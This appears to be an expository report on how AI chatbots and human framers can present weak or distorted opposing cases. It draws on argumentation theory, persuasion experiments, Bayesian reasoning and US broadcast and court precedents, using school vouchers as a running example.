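# Weak opposing cases in AI debates: steelmanning rules and the ideological Turing test

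## Straw men, steelmen and who picks the opposing case

A weak opposing case is an argument for one side of a dispute that is much weaker than the one that side could make for itself. Logic textbooks have warned against such arguments for decades, mostly under the name "straw man." The problem matters for AI because people now ask chatbots to lay out both sides of political and moral questions, and the same program often writes both. The usual advice is to represent the other side at its best. It is hard to check whether a case does this, and it is an open question whether anyone can turn the advice into a test that an AI-written case passes or fails.

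In this report, the proposition is the statement or question being debated. The framer words the proposition, decides which positions count as sides and assigns an advocate, human or AI, to argue each one. A framer may be a user, a company, an operator (a business that builds a product on someone else's model) or the AI itself. The opposing case is the text the listener receives as the argument for the other side, and holders are the people who actually believe that side's position.

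### What a framer decides

A school voucher is public money that a family can spend on fees at a private school. The wording of the question "Should the state give parents school vouchers?" is about as fair as it could be, because it avoids both "school choice", which supporters like, and "privatisation", which opponents like. But the framer also chooses the sides, the advocates and the advocates' instructions.

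In a debate about school vouchers, a framer could set vouchers for every family against no vouchers at all, which leaves out everyone who would give them only to poor families. The side against vouchers could include only defenders of public schools, or also private-school heads who fear that state money will bring state inspectors. Someone then has to argue each side, and the speakers may be unequally matched. For example, an economist with twenty years of voucher research might argue for the policy and a caller to a radio show against it. This step is easy to miss with a chatbot because the same model often argues both sides.

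The instructions given to an advocate can affect the strength of a case as much as the choice of advocate. An advocate told to "make the best case you can, with evidence" will produce very different work from the same advocate told to "mention some common objections." For an AI, the instructions are in a prompt that the reader may never see. So a framer can pass any check for loaded words and still bias the debate in three other ways, sometimes without noticing.

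### Ways to get an opponent wrong

In the textbook straw man, a critic distorts an opponent's position and then refutes the distortion. In an example from Aikin and Casey's *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014), a philosopher wants a professional association to amend its system of job interviews, and a colleague answers that abandoning the system would be a mistake. In a debate about school vouchers, the equivalent would be answering "the state should not pay private-school fees" with the claim that banning private schools would be tyranny.

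A critic can also mislead without distorting anyone's argument. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) identified another form of the fallacy, later called the weak man. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (Ribeiro, 2008) summarises it as misrepresenting the strength of the opposition in general by choosing a relatively weak opponent to answer. In Aikin and Casey's account, the critic picks the weakest of the opponent's actual arguments, defeats it, then draws a larger conclusion about the opponent or the whole position. In their example, a defender of local food offers several reasons, including less petroleum-based fertiliser, shorter transport and support for nearby farms. The critic attacks the claim that shorter transport saves fuel, perhaps soundly, and declares the movement ludicrous.

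The speaker in that exchange need not misquote anyone, which makes the weak man harder to catch than the straw man. It misleads because when a speaker answers only one argument, listeners reasonably assume it was the best one available.

In a hollow man argument, the speaker invents a silly position, attributes it to a vaguely defined group and refutes it. A phrase such as "some say" is often the sign, because it names nobody the listener could check with. Aikin and Casey's example is a 2012 newspaper column by Peggy Noonan, who invented an absurd speech about abortion and insults to women and attributed it to "some left-wing men".

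None of these moves is always a fallacy. Aikin and Casey imagine a woman discussing arguments against gay marriage with someone else and bringing up a blogger's worry that he might next marry his box turtle. She picks a terrible argument, but she does not pretend that it is the best her opponents have, and getting it out of the way may help the conversation. On their account, the fault lies in using the poor argument to close the discussion early or to make the other side look incompetent. A grader therefore has to see the question or heading as well as the text, because the same paragraph can be a good answer to "What is the silliest objection to vouchers?" and a weak man under the heading "The case against".

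Readers are badly placed to judge for themselves whether an opposing case is represented fairly. Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know what the correct representation would be. People often ask a chatbot for the other side of an argument because they don't know it.

### Charity, steelmen and Rapoport's rules

The oldest remedy is the principle of charity. In *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* (2025), the philosopher Katharina Stevens states the version for people arguing with each other, which is that each should interpret the other's argument as giving stronger rather than weaker reasons where the wording and background plausibly allow it, even against their first impression. Defenders of the principle justify it on epistemic grounds, because a clumsy sentence may contain a good reason, and on moral grounds, because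 people who argue in good faith owe each other a real hearing.

A steelman is the strongest version of a position that one can construct. Word Spy's *steel man* entry adds that the term applies particularly when the new version improves on the opponent's original. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *“Steelmanning” and Interpretive Charity*, a law professor contrasts this with charitable reading, which is limited to what the author could have meant. A charitable reader must at some point admit that the author would never have thought of an argument, whereas a steelman doesn't depend on what any particular person said. He adds that charity can make an argument easier to dismiss. For example, a reader might kindly trace a judge's odd opinion to the judge's political philosophy, reject the philosophy, and never deal with the opinion.

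The same professor sometimes sets an exam in which students write up both sides of an argument and receive the lower of the two grades, so they gain nothing by polishing only the side they favour. The exam also counters an excuse he knows well, that someone understands the strongest opposing arguments perfectly and they all happen to be bad. But it can't show whether anyone on the losing side of the case would have argued it that way, because the grader is a lawyer judging legal quality.

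The philosopher Daniel Dennett went at the problem from the opponent's end. In a 2013 book, *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, he set out rules that he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reproduces them. In short, a critic should:

1. restate the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way";
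2. list points of agreement, especially any that are not widely shared;
3. mention anything learned from the target;
4. only then begin to criticise.

The opening rule requires the target to recognise the restated position and find it better put than before. The target judges whether the restatement succeeds, which works well between two people in a room. But when an AI system explains the case against vouchers to a curious parent, no opponent of vouchers is there to approve or object.

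### Four cases against school vouchers

The texts below are invented illustrations, and none quotes a real opponent. The hollow version:

> Some people say that children belong to the state, and that parents should have no say in where they go to school or what they learn there.

Nobody in the voucher dispute needs to defend this position. Someone can believe that parents should be entirely free to choose a private school and still object to the state paying for it. "Some people" also doesn't identify anyone who holds the position, so a reader can't ask them about it.

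The weak version:

> Billionaires bankroll the voucher campaign. What billionaires want is bad for ordinary children, so vouchers are bad for children.

Some opponents do argue like this, and the opening sentence could even be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Who pays for a campaign may be a reason to look at the policy closely, but it doesn't show what a voucher does for a child. A reader who sees only this version will rightly reject it without learning anything about budgets or admissions.

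The typical version:

> Vouchers drain money from the public schools that most children attend. Private schools can turn away pupils they don't want, and they don't answer to voters. Public money should stay in public schools.

This is a guess at what an ordinary opponent would say at a public meeting, and only asking opponents could confirm it. It raises real concerns about money, admissions and accountability. It also has an obvious gap, because it doesn't explain why losing the money for a pupil who leaves is a drain when the school has one fewer child to teach. Its last sentence mostly repeats the conclusion.

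The strongest version:

> Suppose a place in a public school costs the state $12,000 a year and a voucher is worth $8,000. The state saves at most $4,000 on each pupil who switches to a private school and loses $8,000 on each pupil whose family was already paying private fees, so the scheme loses money unless at least two thirds of the vouchers go to switchers. The actual saving is smaller, because a school that loses three pupils from a class of thirty still needs the teacher, the room and the heating. Private schools may also choose whom to admit, so the children who are hardest to teach tend to stay in public schools, where fixed costs are now spread over fewer pupils. Supporters answer that poor families deserve the choice rich families already have. But a voucher that covers part of the fee helps most those who can pay the rest, and a private school may still refuse a child whose parents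 choose it.

A reader can check this one step by step. If *v* is the value of a voucher, *c* the amount a public school saves when a pupil leaves, and *s* the share of vouchers that go to pupils who switch from public school, the state saves money only when *s* is greater than *v*/*c*. With *c* at $12,000, the threshold is 67%. If the school saves only $9,000, the threshold rises to 89%, and below $8,000 no share is enough. A supporter could also use the formula to reply that restricting vouchers to children now in public schools removes much of the fiscal objection. In his earlier statement of the rules, Rapoport wanted debaters to mark out the conditions under which an opponent's view holds, and here the condition is explicit. The text also addresses the supporters' appeal to fairness.

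This case is only provisionally the "strongest", since a good education economist could probably write a stronger one. Its dollar figures are made up, and a version for real use would need a real state's budget and the research on how vouchers affect pupils' test scores.

### Faithfulness and strength

These judgements have used two standards, faithfulness and strength. Faithfulness is how far people who hold the opposing view recognise the case as theirs. Strength is how good the argument is compared with the best available for that side. People who ask for the other side "at its best" tend not to distinguish between the two.

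The typical version is probably faithful but only moderately strong. Many opponents would agree with it, yet it offers little to a parent whose local school is failing.

Presenting the strongest version of an opposing case can also misrepresent the people who hold it. Imagine a teacher who opposes vouchers because she thinks children of different incomes and religions should grow up in the same classrooms. She might agree that the budget argument against vouchers is clever but say it isn't her reason. If every voucher went to a student who switched from a public school, so that the state saved money, the budget argument would fail and she would still oppose vouchers. An AI that gave a listener the budget argument as "what opponents believe" would have misinformed them about her, even if the argument was better reasoned than one she might have offered herself.

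Another problem is deciding whose recognition counts. "State money will bring state control of private schools" can be developed into a serious argument against vouchers, and a libertarian might gladly endorse it, but the teacher would not recognize it as their own view. An opposing case can only be faithful to the views of a particular group, so a faithfulness score means little until the framer has said which group.

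People whose arguments have been steelmanned have complained about this mismatch. Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who says steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". In the same post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and says steelmanning usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison. That is probably too strong. But even a defender of the practice, replying to Bensinger in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), accepts that people who think they are improving an argument sometimes make it worse. A steelman can therefore fail on both standards at once, and its writer may not notice.

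Stevens points out that "stronger" can mean stronger from the interpreter's point of view, which she calls egocentric charity, or from the arguer's, which she calls emic charity. Egocentric charity risks using the other person's argument to express the interpreter's own ideas. Emic charity may explain why the teacher finds her reason compelling without giving the listener any cause to take it seriously. Stevens recommends combining the two by working out how the matter looks to the arguer and then looking for what in that view could count as a reason for someone outside it. In the teacher's case, the interpreter would start from shared classrooms and build the best case for them, leaving the budget as a side issue.

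The economist Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test is meant to test how faithfully a person can represent an opposing view. Under LessWrong's definition, a person passes by presenting an opposing ideology so convincingly that observers can't reliably tell them from a true believer.

Improving one side's argument can also be unfair to the other side. Aikin and Casey call an argument that a third party has improved an "iron man", and their main example is a 2012 television interview. Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with Ronald Reagan's record of raising them. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger then defended Cantor with a much better claim, that taxes were lower overall by the end of Reagan's time in office, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. The improved claim made her accurate question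 look like a blunder. Lewiński argues more generally in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012) that an analyst who is charitable to one party in a discussion easily becomes uncharitable to the other.

The same thing can happen with vouchers. Suppose an opponent makes the billionaire argument and a supporter rebuts it. If an AI summary then says the opponent was making the budget argument all along, the supporter will seem to have dodged the issue. The summary could avoid this by giving both arguments and saying which one the opponent made.

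## What hearing a weak opposing case does to a listener

Psychology experiments going back to 1961 suggest that a parent who reads a poor argument against school vouchers may be worse off than one who reads no argument against them. If the text also refutes the poor argument, she may be harder to persuade when she comes across a good one. Even if nobody refutes it, she may take its weakness as a sign that opponents of vouchers have nothing better.

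### Inoculation

The psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis expected that meeting a weakened argument against a belief would help a person resist a strong one later, much as exposure to a weakened virus helps the body resist the real one. Their 1961 experiment used "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people have never had to defend them, such as the value of brushing one's teeth often. For some truisms, students read arguments against the belief along with a refutation. For others, they read only arguments in favour, or nothing. A few days later they read a strong attack. Belief fell least for the truisms where students had already read refuted opposing arguments.

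The original article gave too few statistics to show how large the effect was. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 679 students at three Dutch universities. The two truisms were that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education is important. Students in the two treatment groups read essays of 700 to 800 words. Everyone then rated both beliefs from 1 (definitely false) to 15 (definitely true). Two to seven days later, they read a strong attack on each belief and rated both again.

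| What students read first | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterarguments with refutations | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Nothing | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

The students who read only supporting arguments were the most confident before the attack and lost the most confidence after it. So a one-sided text left them more open to a later attack than a text that presented opposing arguments and refuted them.

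The difference is smaller than the last column suggests, because the students who read refuted counterarguments started lowest. After the attack, they scored only 0.5 to 0.6 points above the other two groups. On antibiotics alone, their drop did not differ reliably from the drop among students who had read nothing (1.06 points against 1.40). Fransen and colleagues also did not measure belief until after the treatment, and then excluded 188 students who scored below 10 on either truism, so the treatment may have affected who stayed in the sample.

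The usual estimate for inoculation experiments in general comes from a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains. Fransen and colleagues give its results as an effect size *f* of 0.11 compared with supporting arguments and about 0.21 compared with no treatment. These are modest effects, equivalent to gaps of roughly 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The Dutch replication found 0.26 and 0.21 on the same measure.

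It is less clear whether the protection extends to arguments the listener has not seen refuted. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this with 168 students at the University of Illinois and four health truisms, including yearly chest X-rays and yearly visits to the doctor. Belief averaged 12.44 on a 15-point scale without any attack and 9.94 after an attack alone. Students who had first read a refutation of the arguments in the attack stayed at 12.16. But when the attack used new arguments, belief fell to 9.96, so the refutation gave practically no protection. It helped against new arguments only when students had also read arguments supporting the truism, which kept belief at about 11.2. Later inoculation research found that protection did extend to arguments the treatment had never mentioned, though it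 faded after about two weeks.

An AI answer that raises the billionaire argument against vouchers and then refutes it follows the same steps as McGuire's treatment, even if unintentionally. It may make the reader more resistant only to the billionaire argument, or also to the budget argument, which the answer never addressed. The effect is probably weaker in a live political dispute than in the truism experiments, because vouchers are not a truism and a reader who has already heard several objections to them gains less resistance from hearing a weak one.

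Researchers mostly recommend inoculation as a defence against misinformation, and Fransen and colleagues suggest trying it on vaccination and climate change. But the procedure does not require the protected belief to be true. McGuire filled his refutations with what he called "(purportedly) factual information". The messages still worked, and he told the students afterwards that he had prepared them "strictly for propaganda purposes".

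### Weak support that lowers belief

Inoculation needs somebody to refute the weak argument. In other experiments a weak argument hurt its own side with no refutation at all.

Brown University psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found that weak evidence for a claim can lower people's belief in it, which they named the weak evidence effect (Brown University, 2011). They asked people how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. People who first read that a bill passed by the Senate offered buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than people who read nothing about the credit. Yet people who saw only the tax-credit sentence rated it as evidence *for* wider adoption, according to *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a summary of the research. Another question asked whether Republicans would win the House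 of Representatives in 2010, and the weak evidence was a newspaper's endorsement of one Republican candidate in Colorado (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013).

Fernbach and colleagues attribute the effect to how people search for causes. A reader looks at the tax credit, finds it weak, and doesn't go on to consider petrol prices or better batteries. On this account, the effect doesn't depend on who offered the evidence or why.

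It matters a great deal who writes a reference letter. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed 95 undergraduates at Cardiff University a fictional application from James Driver, who wanted to study mathematics. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, then read a reference and rated him again. The weak reference said only that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart".

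When the referee was the mathematics teacher who had taught James throughout his A-level course, this faint praise lowered his ratings. When the referee was a personal tutor who met him once a term, it had no reliable effect. In a third group, the teacher first praised James's mathematical ability at length, and the remark about punctuality then raised his ratings a little. The difference between teacher and tutor is the weakest of these results, because it was significant only on a one-tailed test.

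The explanation is that the students noticed what the teacher had left out. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, call this an inference from critical missing evidence. It is often sound. Their example in the earlier paper is a railway timetable. If the timetable doesn't list Oxford, a passenger can conclude that the train does not stop there, because timetables list every stop. The conclusion is weaker if the list might be incomplete.

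In symbols, let *h* be the hypothesis that James is a good mathematician and *n* the fact that the reference is silent about his mathematics. Then

P(not *h* | *n*) = P(*n* | not *h*) × P(not *h*) / P(*n*)

Silence is evidence against James whenever the referee would be more likely to keep quiet about a bad mathematician than about a good one (P(*n* | *h*) is smaller than P(*n* | not *h*)). This is true of a teacher who wishes James well but won't lie. A tutor who knows nothing about his mathematics would be silent either way, so the tutor's silence would not be evidence. Harris and colleagues asked the students for these probabilities. Of the 62 who had read only the weak reference and answered, 58 gave figures that made silence evidence against James. None of the other four showed the faint-praise effect.

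Many other factors affect how people read real references, so *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) uses a simpler game. Five hidden sticks are each between one and nine inches long. A contestant who can see them all wants a judge to believe that they average more than five inches, and may reveal only one. Taken at face value, a six-inch stick mildly supports that claim. But if the contestant has shown the longest stick available, the other four are at most six inches long. If every length from one to six is equally likely, those four average 3.5 inches, so the expected average of all five is four inches.

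Barnett and colleagues asked 723 participants which stick they expected a contestant to show, and then had them act as judges. The 485 who expected the strongest stick rated the contestant's claim at 34.7 on average after seeing weak evidence, on a scale where 50 means undecided. The other 238 averaged 50.1. The researchers did not assign these expectations, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result. Still, this is the closest these experiments come to testing a listener who judges a side by what its advocate came up with.

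### The same inference in Bayes' rule

Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that the opponents of vouchers are right, then reads a weak opposing case. How far her belief should fall depends on how much more likely an advocate was to write a weak case if the opponents are wrong than if they are right.

Take an able advocate first, one who knows the subject and is trying hard. Say that such an advocate produces a weak case with probability 0.2 if the side is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, since a wrong side offers less to work with. Then

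P(right | weak) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2

Now suppose the framer handicapped the advocate, perhaps with an instruction to "mention some common objections" in two sentences. The case will then be weak with probability 0.95 whether the side is right or wrong. Because the two likelihoods are equal, the reader should stay at 0.5.

Usually she can't see the instructions. If she gives a handicap even odds, she has to average over both possibilities:

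P(weak | right) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.575

P(weak | wrong) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.875

P(right | weak) = 0.575 / (0.575 + 0.875) ≈ 0.40

This is higher than 0.35, the midpoint between 0.2 and 0.5, because a weak case also gives her reason to suspect a handicap. On these numbers, her probability that the framer handicapped the advocate should rise from 0.5 to about 0.66. The table gives the result for other starting suspicions.

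| Probability of a handicap, before reading | Belief that the side is right, after reading a weak case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

These probabilities are invented, but they show how a weak opponent can mislead a reader more than no opponent. A reader who hears nothing about the case against vouchers, from a source that never promised to cover it, has no reason to move from 0.5. If she reads a case by a handicapped advocate and believes the advocate is able, she drops to 0.2 without having learned anything about vouchers. Even a cautious reader, who thinks the advocate is as likely to be handicapped as not, drops to 0.40. She has reasoned correctly from what she knows, but the framer knows about the handicap and can predict which way she will move.

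Because chatbots answer questions on nearly everything, a reader is likely to treat one as an expert on the topic and mistakenly assume that it would have mentioned a better argument if there were one.

The drop to 0.2 assumes that even an able advocate struggles with a bad cause. An advocate who can write a strong case for almost anything, say with probability 0.95 on either side, will write a weak one equally rarely whether the side is right or wrong. A weak case from that advocate is therefore no evidence about vouchers, though it is good evidence about the advocate's instructions or effort. So as AI systems get better at arguing any position, a weak opposing case from one of them should lower a well-informed reader's belief less. But if Fernbach and colleagues are right that people simply focus on the weak reason in front of them, knowing about the handicap may do little to help ordinary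 readers make this adjustment.

### Do straw men persuade?

The weak arguments discussed so far were real ones, but an advocate can also misstate an opponent's argument. A few experiments have tested whether this wins over an audience, and the results are less alarming than a reader of the textbooks might expect.

*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) summarises an early test of straw man arguments by Bizer, Kozak and Holterman (2009). Participants read statements by two fictitious candidates for public office and said which they preferred. In some versions, one candidate used a straw man. The researchers also told some participants that the race was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one. Across all participants, the straw man made no difference. The candidate who used it benefited only in the distant race, where participants had little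 reason to read closely. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly.

In experiments by Schumann and colleagues, also summarised by Younis, speakers who used a straw man won less agreement than speakers who gave comparable but fair messages. Participants also found the straw man less acceptable when the speaker introduced it with the French word *puisque* ("since"), perhaps because the word drew attention to the speaker's claim about what the opponent had said.

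Younis then ran three experiments of his own, each with 200 participants, who read six short exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B restated them accurately, misrepresented them or skipped them, and then gave the same argument for the other charity in every version. Misrepresenting A's arguments lowered Speaker B's ratings by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale for trustworthiness and by about 0.7 points for reasonableness. It did not change how persuasive participants found the speaker or which charity they said they would choose. Restating A's arguments accurately did no better than skipping them on any of these measures.

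The speaker who misrepresented Speaker A gained nothing and lost some trust, which seems encouraging for people who argue fairly. However, the participants had just read what Speaker A really said. In a separate check, other participants rated the accuracy of the misrepresentations at 2.5 out of 7, against 4.9 for the fair restatements, so people could generally tell them apart. A chatbot user usually has no original for comparison, which puts her closer to the inattentive voter in the 2009 experiment. Younis did not measure whether each participant noticed the distortion, so his results can't show what happens when nobody notices it.

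Stevens (2021) argues in *Fooling the Victim* that some straw men fool even the people whose views they distort, including people who have forgotten some of their reasons for a belief and people who lack the concepts to express those reasons. The teacher who opposes vouchers for the sake of shared classrooms might, for example, accept a clumsy version of her view as her own. If a check relies on people to recognise their own position, they could therefore approve a case that leaves out their best reasons.

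### Why mention the other side at all?

Persuaders often mention the other side despite these risks, and research on two-sided messages explains why. Communication researchers distinguish messages that refute opposing arguments from messages that only acknowledge them. According to Younis, a 1999 meta-analysis by Daniel O'Keefe found that messages with a refutation were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, messages that only acknowledged opposing arguments were no more credible or persuasive than one-sided ones. This second finding fits Younis's own result, since his Speaker B restated the opposing arguments without answering them.

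A framer who wants to win therefore has a reason to include an opponent, as long as someone refutes that opponent. This research compares messages with and without a refutation, but it doesn't establish how good the refuted arguments were. If refuting a weak argument adds as much credibility as refuting a strong one, a weak man is the easier choice, and the inoculation results suggest that the other side will find the audience harder to persuade later. Readers may trust an answer more because it presents both sides, although the presence of a second side is little evidence of how well that side is argued.

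All these results come from messages that researchers wrote or attributed to human speakers, except for one study that used sticks. Work on AI-written arguments has asked somewhat different questions. In one project, language models rewrote counter-arguments from a Reddit debating forum in various styles, 38,000 in all, and the researchers assessed their rhetorical quality and persuasiveness. To find out how a weak AI-written case affects belief in its own side, an experimenter would have to give some readers a weak case, some a strong one and some none, then ask each group how likely that side is to be right. Half the readers of the weak case could also see the prompt that produced it. If their belief recovered, the harm would come from a mistaken inference about the advocate, and showing people the prompt would be a simple remedy. If it didn't recover, the only remedy would be a better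 opposing case.

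## How courts and broadcast regulators treated hand-picked opponents

One way to prevent weak opposing cases is to control who argues the opposing side. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in 1859 that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them. American regulators and judges have since applied similar ideas to radio stations and lawsuits, and psychologists have tested whether listeners benefit more from an argument when the speaker believes it.

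### Mill's argument for hearing believers

In chapter 2 of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), he supposes that a person's opinion is true and asks what is lost if nobody contests it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Wherever people can differ, the truth depends on weighing two sets of reasons. Geometry is an exception, because all the argument is on one side.
2. In morals, religion and politics, about three-quarters of the case for any opinion consists in disposing of whatever seems to favour a rival opinion.
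3. So a person who can't answer the other side's reasons, or doesn't know them, has no ground for preferring his own view and ought to suspend judgment.
4. He won't learn those reasons properly from his own teachers, who state them in their own way and attach refutations.
5. He therefore has to hear them from people who believe them and "defend them in earnest".

Mill gives little argument for the fourth step, which rules out the hand-picked opponent. McGuire's inoculation experiments offer some support for it, since giving his students opposing arguments with refutations attached made them harder to persuade.

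Mill also wants the listener to know the arguments "in their most plausible and persuasive form". He seems to assume that believers will supply this, since they have the motive and have usually thought about the subject for longer. But a caller who tells a radio host that vouchers must be bad because billionaires like them may be sincere. Someone framing a debate who wanted a weak opponent could choose such a caller and still meet Mill's demand for a believer. Skilled advocates can also argue a case well without believing it. Mill praises Cicero, the Roman orator, for studying his adversary's case at least as hard as his own.

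Mill does allow substitutes, but only when an important truth has no real opponents left. He then wants people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. He mentions Socratic dialogues and medieval school disputations as older ways of doing this. School vouchers have plenty of real opponents, so on a strict reading Mill would reject any case against vouchers from an assigned advocate, human or AI, however good the text. On a looser reading, belief matters only because it brings effort and knowledge, so an advocate who has both will do.

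Mill also considers the argument for leaving experts to answer objections on everyone's behalf. He replies that nobody can tell whether an answer is satisfactory unless the objectors have a chance to show that it isn't. Opponents therefore need to respond to the answers as well as make their case, and a text written on their behalf can't do that.

### The Fairness Doctrine

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, enforced the Fairness Doctrine from 1949 to 1987. As the U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the doctrine required stations to cover public issues adequately and reflect opposing views accurately. A station had to pay for the other side's programme if no sponsor would, and had to obtain a suitable one itself if nobody offered one. A separate law gave rival election candidates equal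 opportunities to appear.

On most issues, the station still decided who would present the other side, and it could do so itself. In its 1949 report, the FCC said it expected a station that received a request for airtime to consider whether someone else would be a more appropriate spokesman. A station that supported school vouchers could, in principle, have turned down the head of a teachers' union and invited a less persuasive speaker.

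The FCC took this choice away in two situations, spelled out in rules it adopted in 1967. If a station broadcast an attack on someone's honesty or character while discussing a controversial issue, it had to notify the target within a week, send a script, tape or summary, and offer time to reply. If a station endorsed a candidate in an editorial, it had to make a similar offer to the other candidates within 24 hours.

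The *Red Lion* case began with a 15-minute broadcast on a Pennsylvania station, WGCB, in November 1964. In it, the Reverend Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give him time whether or not he paid.

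The Supreme Court upheld both the order and the 1967 rules, mainly because frequencies are scarce. If a hundred people want to broadcast and there is room for ten, nobody has a constitutional right to a licence, and the government may require those who get one to share it. The Court put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters. It also thought the FCC could reasonably conclude that people under attack would present their own side better than the station that had attacked them would.

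The Court supports this last point in a footnote quoting Mill, who wrote that it isn't enough to hear adversaries' arguments from one's own teachers, and that one must hear them from people who actually believe them. The Court ends the quotation just before Mill's next requirement, that one know the arguments in their "most plausible and persuasive form".

The Court also asked for less than Mill did. It wrote that the expression of opposing views "need not be confined solely to the broadcasters themselves as proxies". This allowed the FCC to bring in outside speakers but did not forbid stations to speak for their critics, which they could still do on ordinary issues. Mill might not have welcomed even this much regulation. In the same chapter, he counts misrepresenting an opponent's opinion among the gravest offences in debate, but he thought the law should not punish it because people so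 often do it in good faith.

### What went wrong with balance by rule

Broadcasters told the Court that the rules would make them avoid controversy, because a station that aired an attack or an editorial might have to give free reply time to a person it disliked. The Court called the danger speculative. It said that the FCC could insist on coverage of public issues, and that the Court could reconsider if the rules reduced the amount or quality of coverage. In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine was discouraging controversial programmes, and two years later it stopped enforcing the doctrine. The rules on personal attacks and political editorials lasted until 2000.

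A duty to cover each side can also produce false balance. Someone has to decide which positions count as sides, and a sincere, fluent spokesman for a fringe view may leave listeners thinking that experts are evenly split. Mill accepted that some questions, such as those in geometry, have only one side, but he gave no test for recognising them. He also thought students of astronomy should still learn why the sun doesn't go round the earth. A newspaper had the same problem decades after the doctrine ended, when its AI tool began adding opposing views to articles.

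The doctrine also had the FCC, a government agency, judge whether political programmes were fair. Licences then lasted no more than three years, so a station that displeased the FCC risked soon losing its licence. The Court in *Red Lion* left difficult questions open, including what it would do if an official view came to dominate broadcasting. In 1972 a federal appeals court, in *Brandywine-Main Line Radio Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, upheld the FCC's refusal to renew WXUR's licence. The FCC had refused partly because the station broke the Fairness Doctrine. WXUR's AM and FM services were the only stations in Media, Pennsylvania, so the town lost its local broadcaster partly because of a rule meant to bring more voices on air.

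### Lawsuits between friends

A federal court can dismiss a lawsuit in which one side picked its own opponent. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real "cases" and "controversies", and a lawsuit that two people stage to get a ruling they both want does not qualify.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lord v. Veazie* (1850) concerned navigation on the Penobscot River in Maine. In August 1848 John Veazie signed a contract selling Nathaniel Lord 250 shares in a canal and railroad company for $6,000. Veazie promised in the contract that the company's stockholders had the right to use the river. A month later Lord sued over that promise. The two men agreed on the facts and asked the lower court to rule for Veazie as a formality, so they could take the legal question to the Supreme Court.

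Neither Lord nor Veazie told the people on the other side of the real dispute about the case. The state legislature had granted William and Daniel Moor the sole right to navigate the river. Wyman Moor, who was already fighting Veazie over that right in a Maine court, found out about the case and asked the Supreme Court to dismiss it. He alleged that Lord and Veazie were brothers-in-law.

Chief Justice Roger Taney found that Lord and his opponent had made the contract to create the lawsuit and that both wanted the same answer. Lord would lose his claim if the stockholders had the right to use the river, but he would then own shares in a company with that right. Taney treated the lower court's judgment as void and called the proceeding a contempt of court.

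Taney did not object to opponents being friendly, as long as they really wanted different results. He approved of what lawyers call an amicable action, in which the parties agree on facts they know to be true, skip formalities and save each other expense.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Johnson* (1943) is closer to a debate with an assigned advocate. A tenant named Roach sued his landlord for charging more than a wartime rent-control rule allowed. The landlord argued that the law behind the rule was unconstitutional, and the district court agreed. But the landlord had asked Roach to bring the suit. Roach sued under a false name, and the landlord's lawyer found a lawyer for him. Roach never hired, paid or met that lawyer. He did not read the complaint, and he learned from a local newspaper how much money he was demanding. His lawyer apparently filed no brief.

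The Supreme Court vacated the decision and ordered the lower court to dismiss the suit because one party had dominated it and the other had taken no active part. The government did not claim that anyone had given the lower court false facts, and the judge had received a real defence of the law, because the government had joined the case and filed a brief. The Supreme Court did not consider whether better arguments for rent control would have changed the result.

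### Signs of real opposition

According to the encyclopedia entry *Collusive Suit*, a court can dismiss a suit if the supposed opponents manufactured it, if one party controls or finances both sides, or if both parties want the same ruling. One problem in *Muskrat v. United States*, a test case about the allocation of Indian land, was that tribal funds held in the US Treasury were to cover the lawyers' fees on both sides, according to Chan Robles' *Adverse Litigants*. Most of these signs would be easy to look for in a debate about vouchers.

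| Question | Sign of a staged lawsuit | Equivalent in a voucher debate |
|---|---|---|
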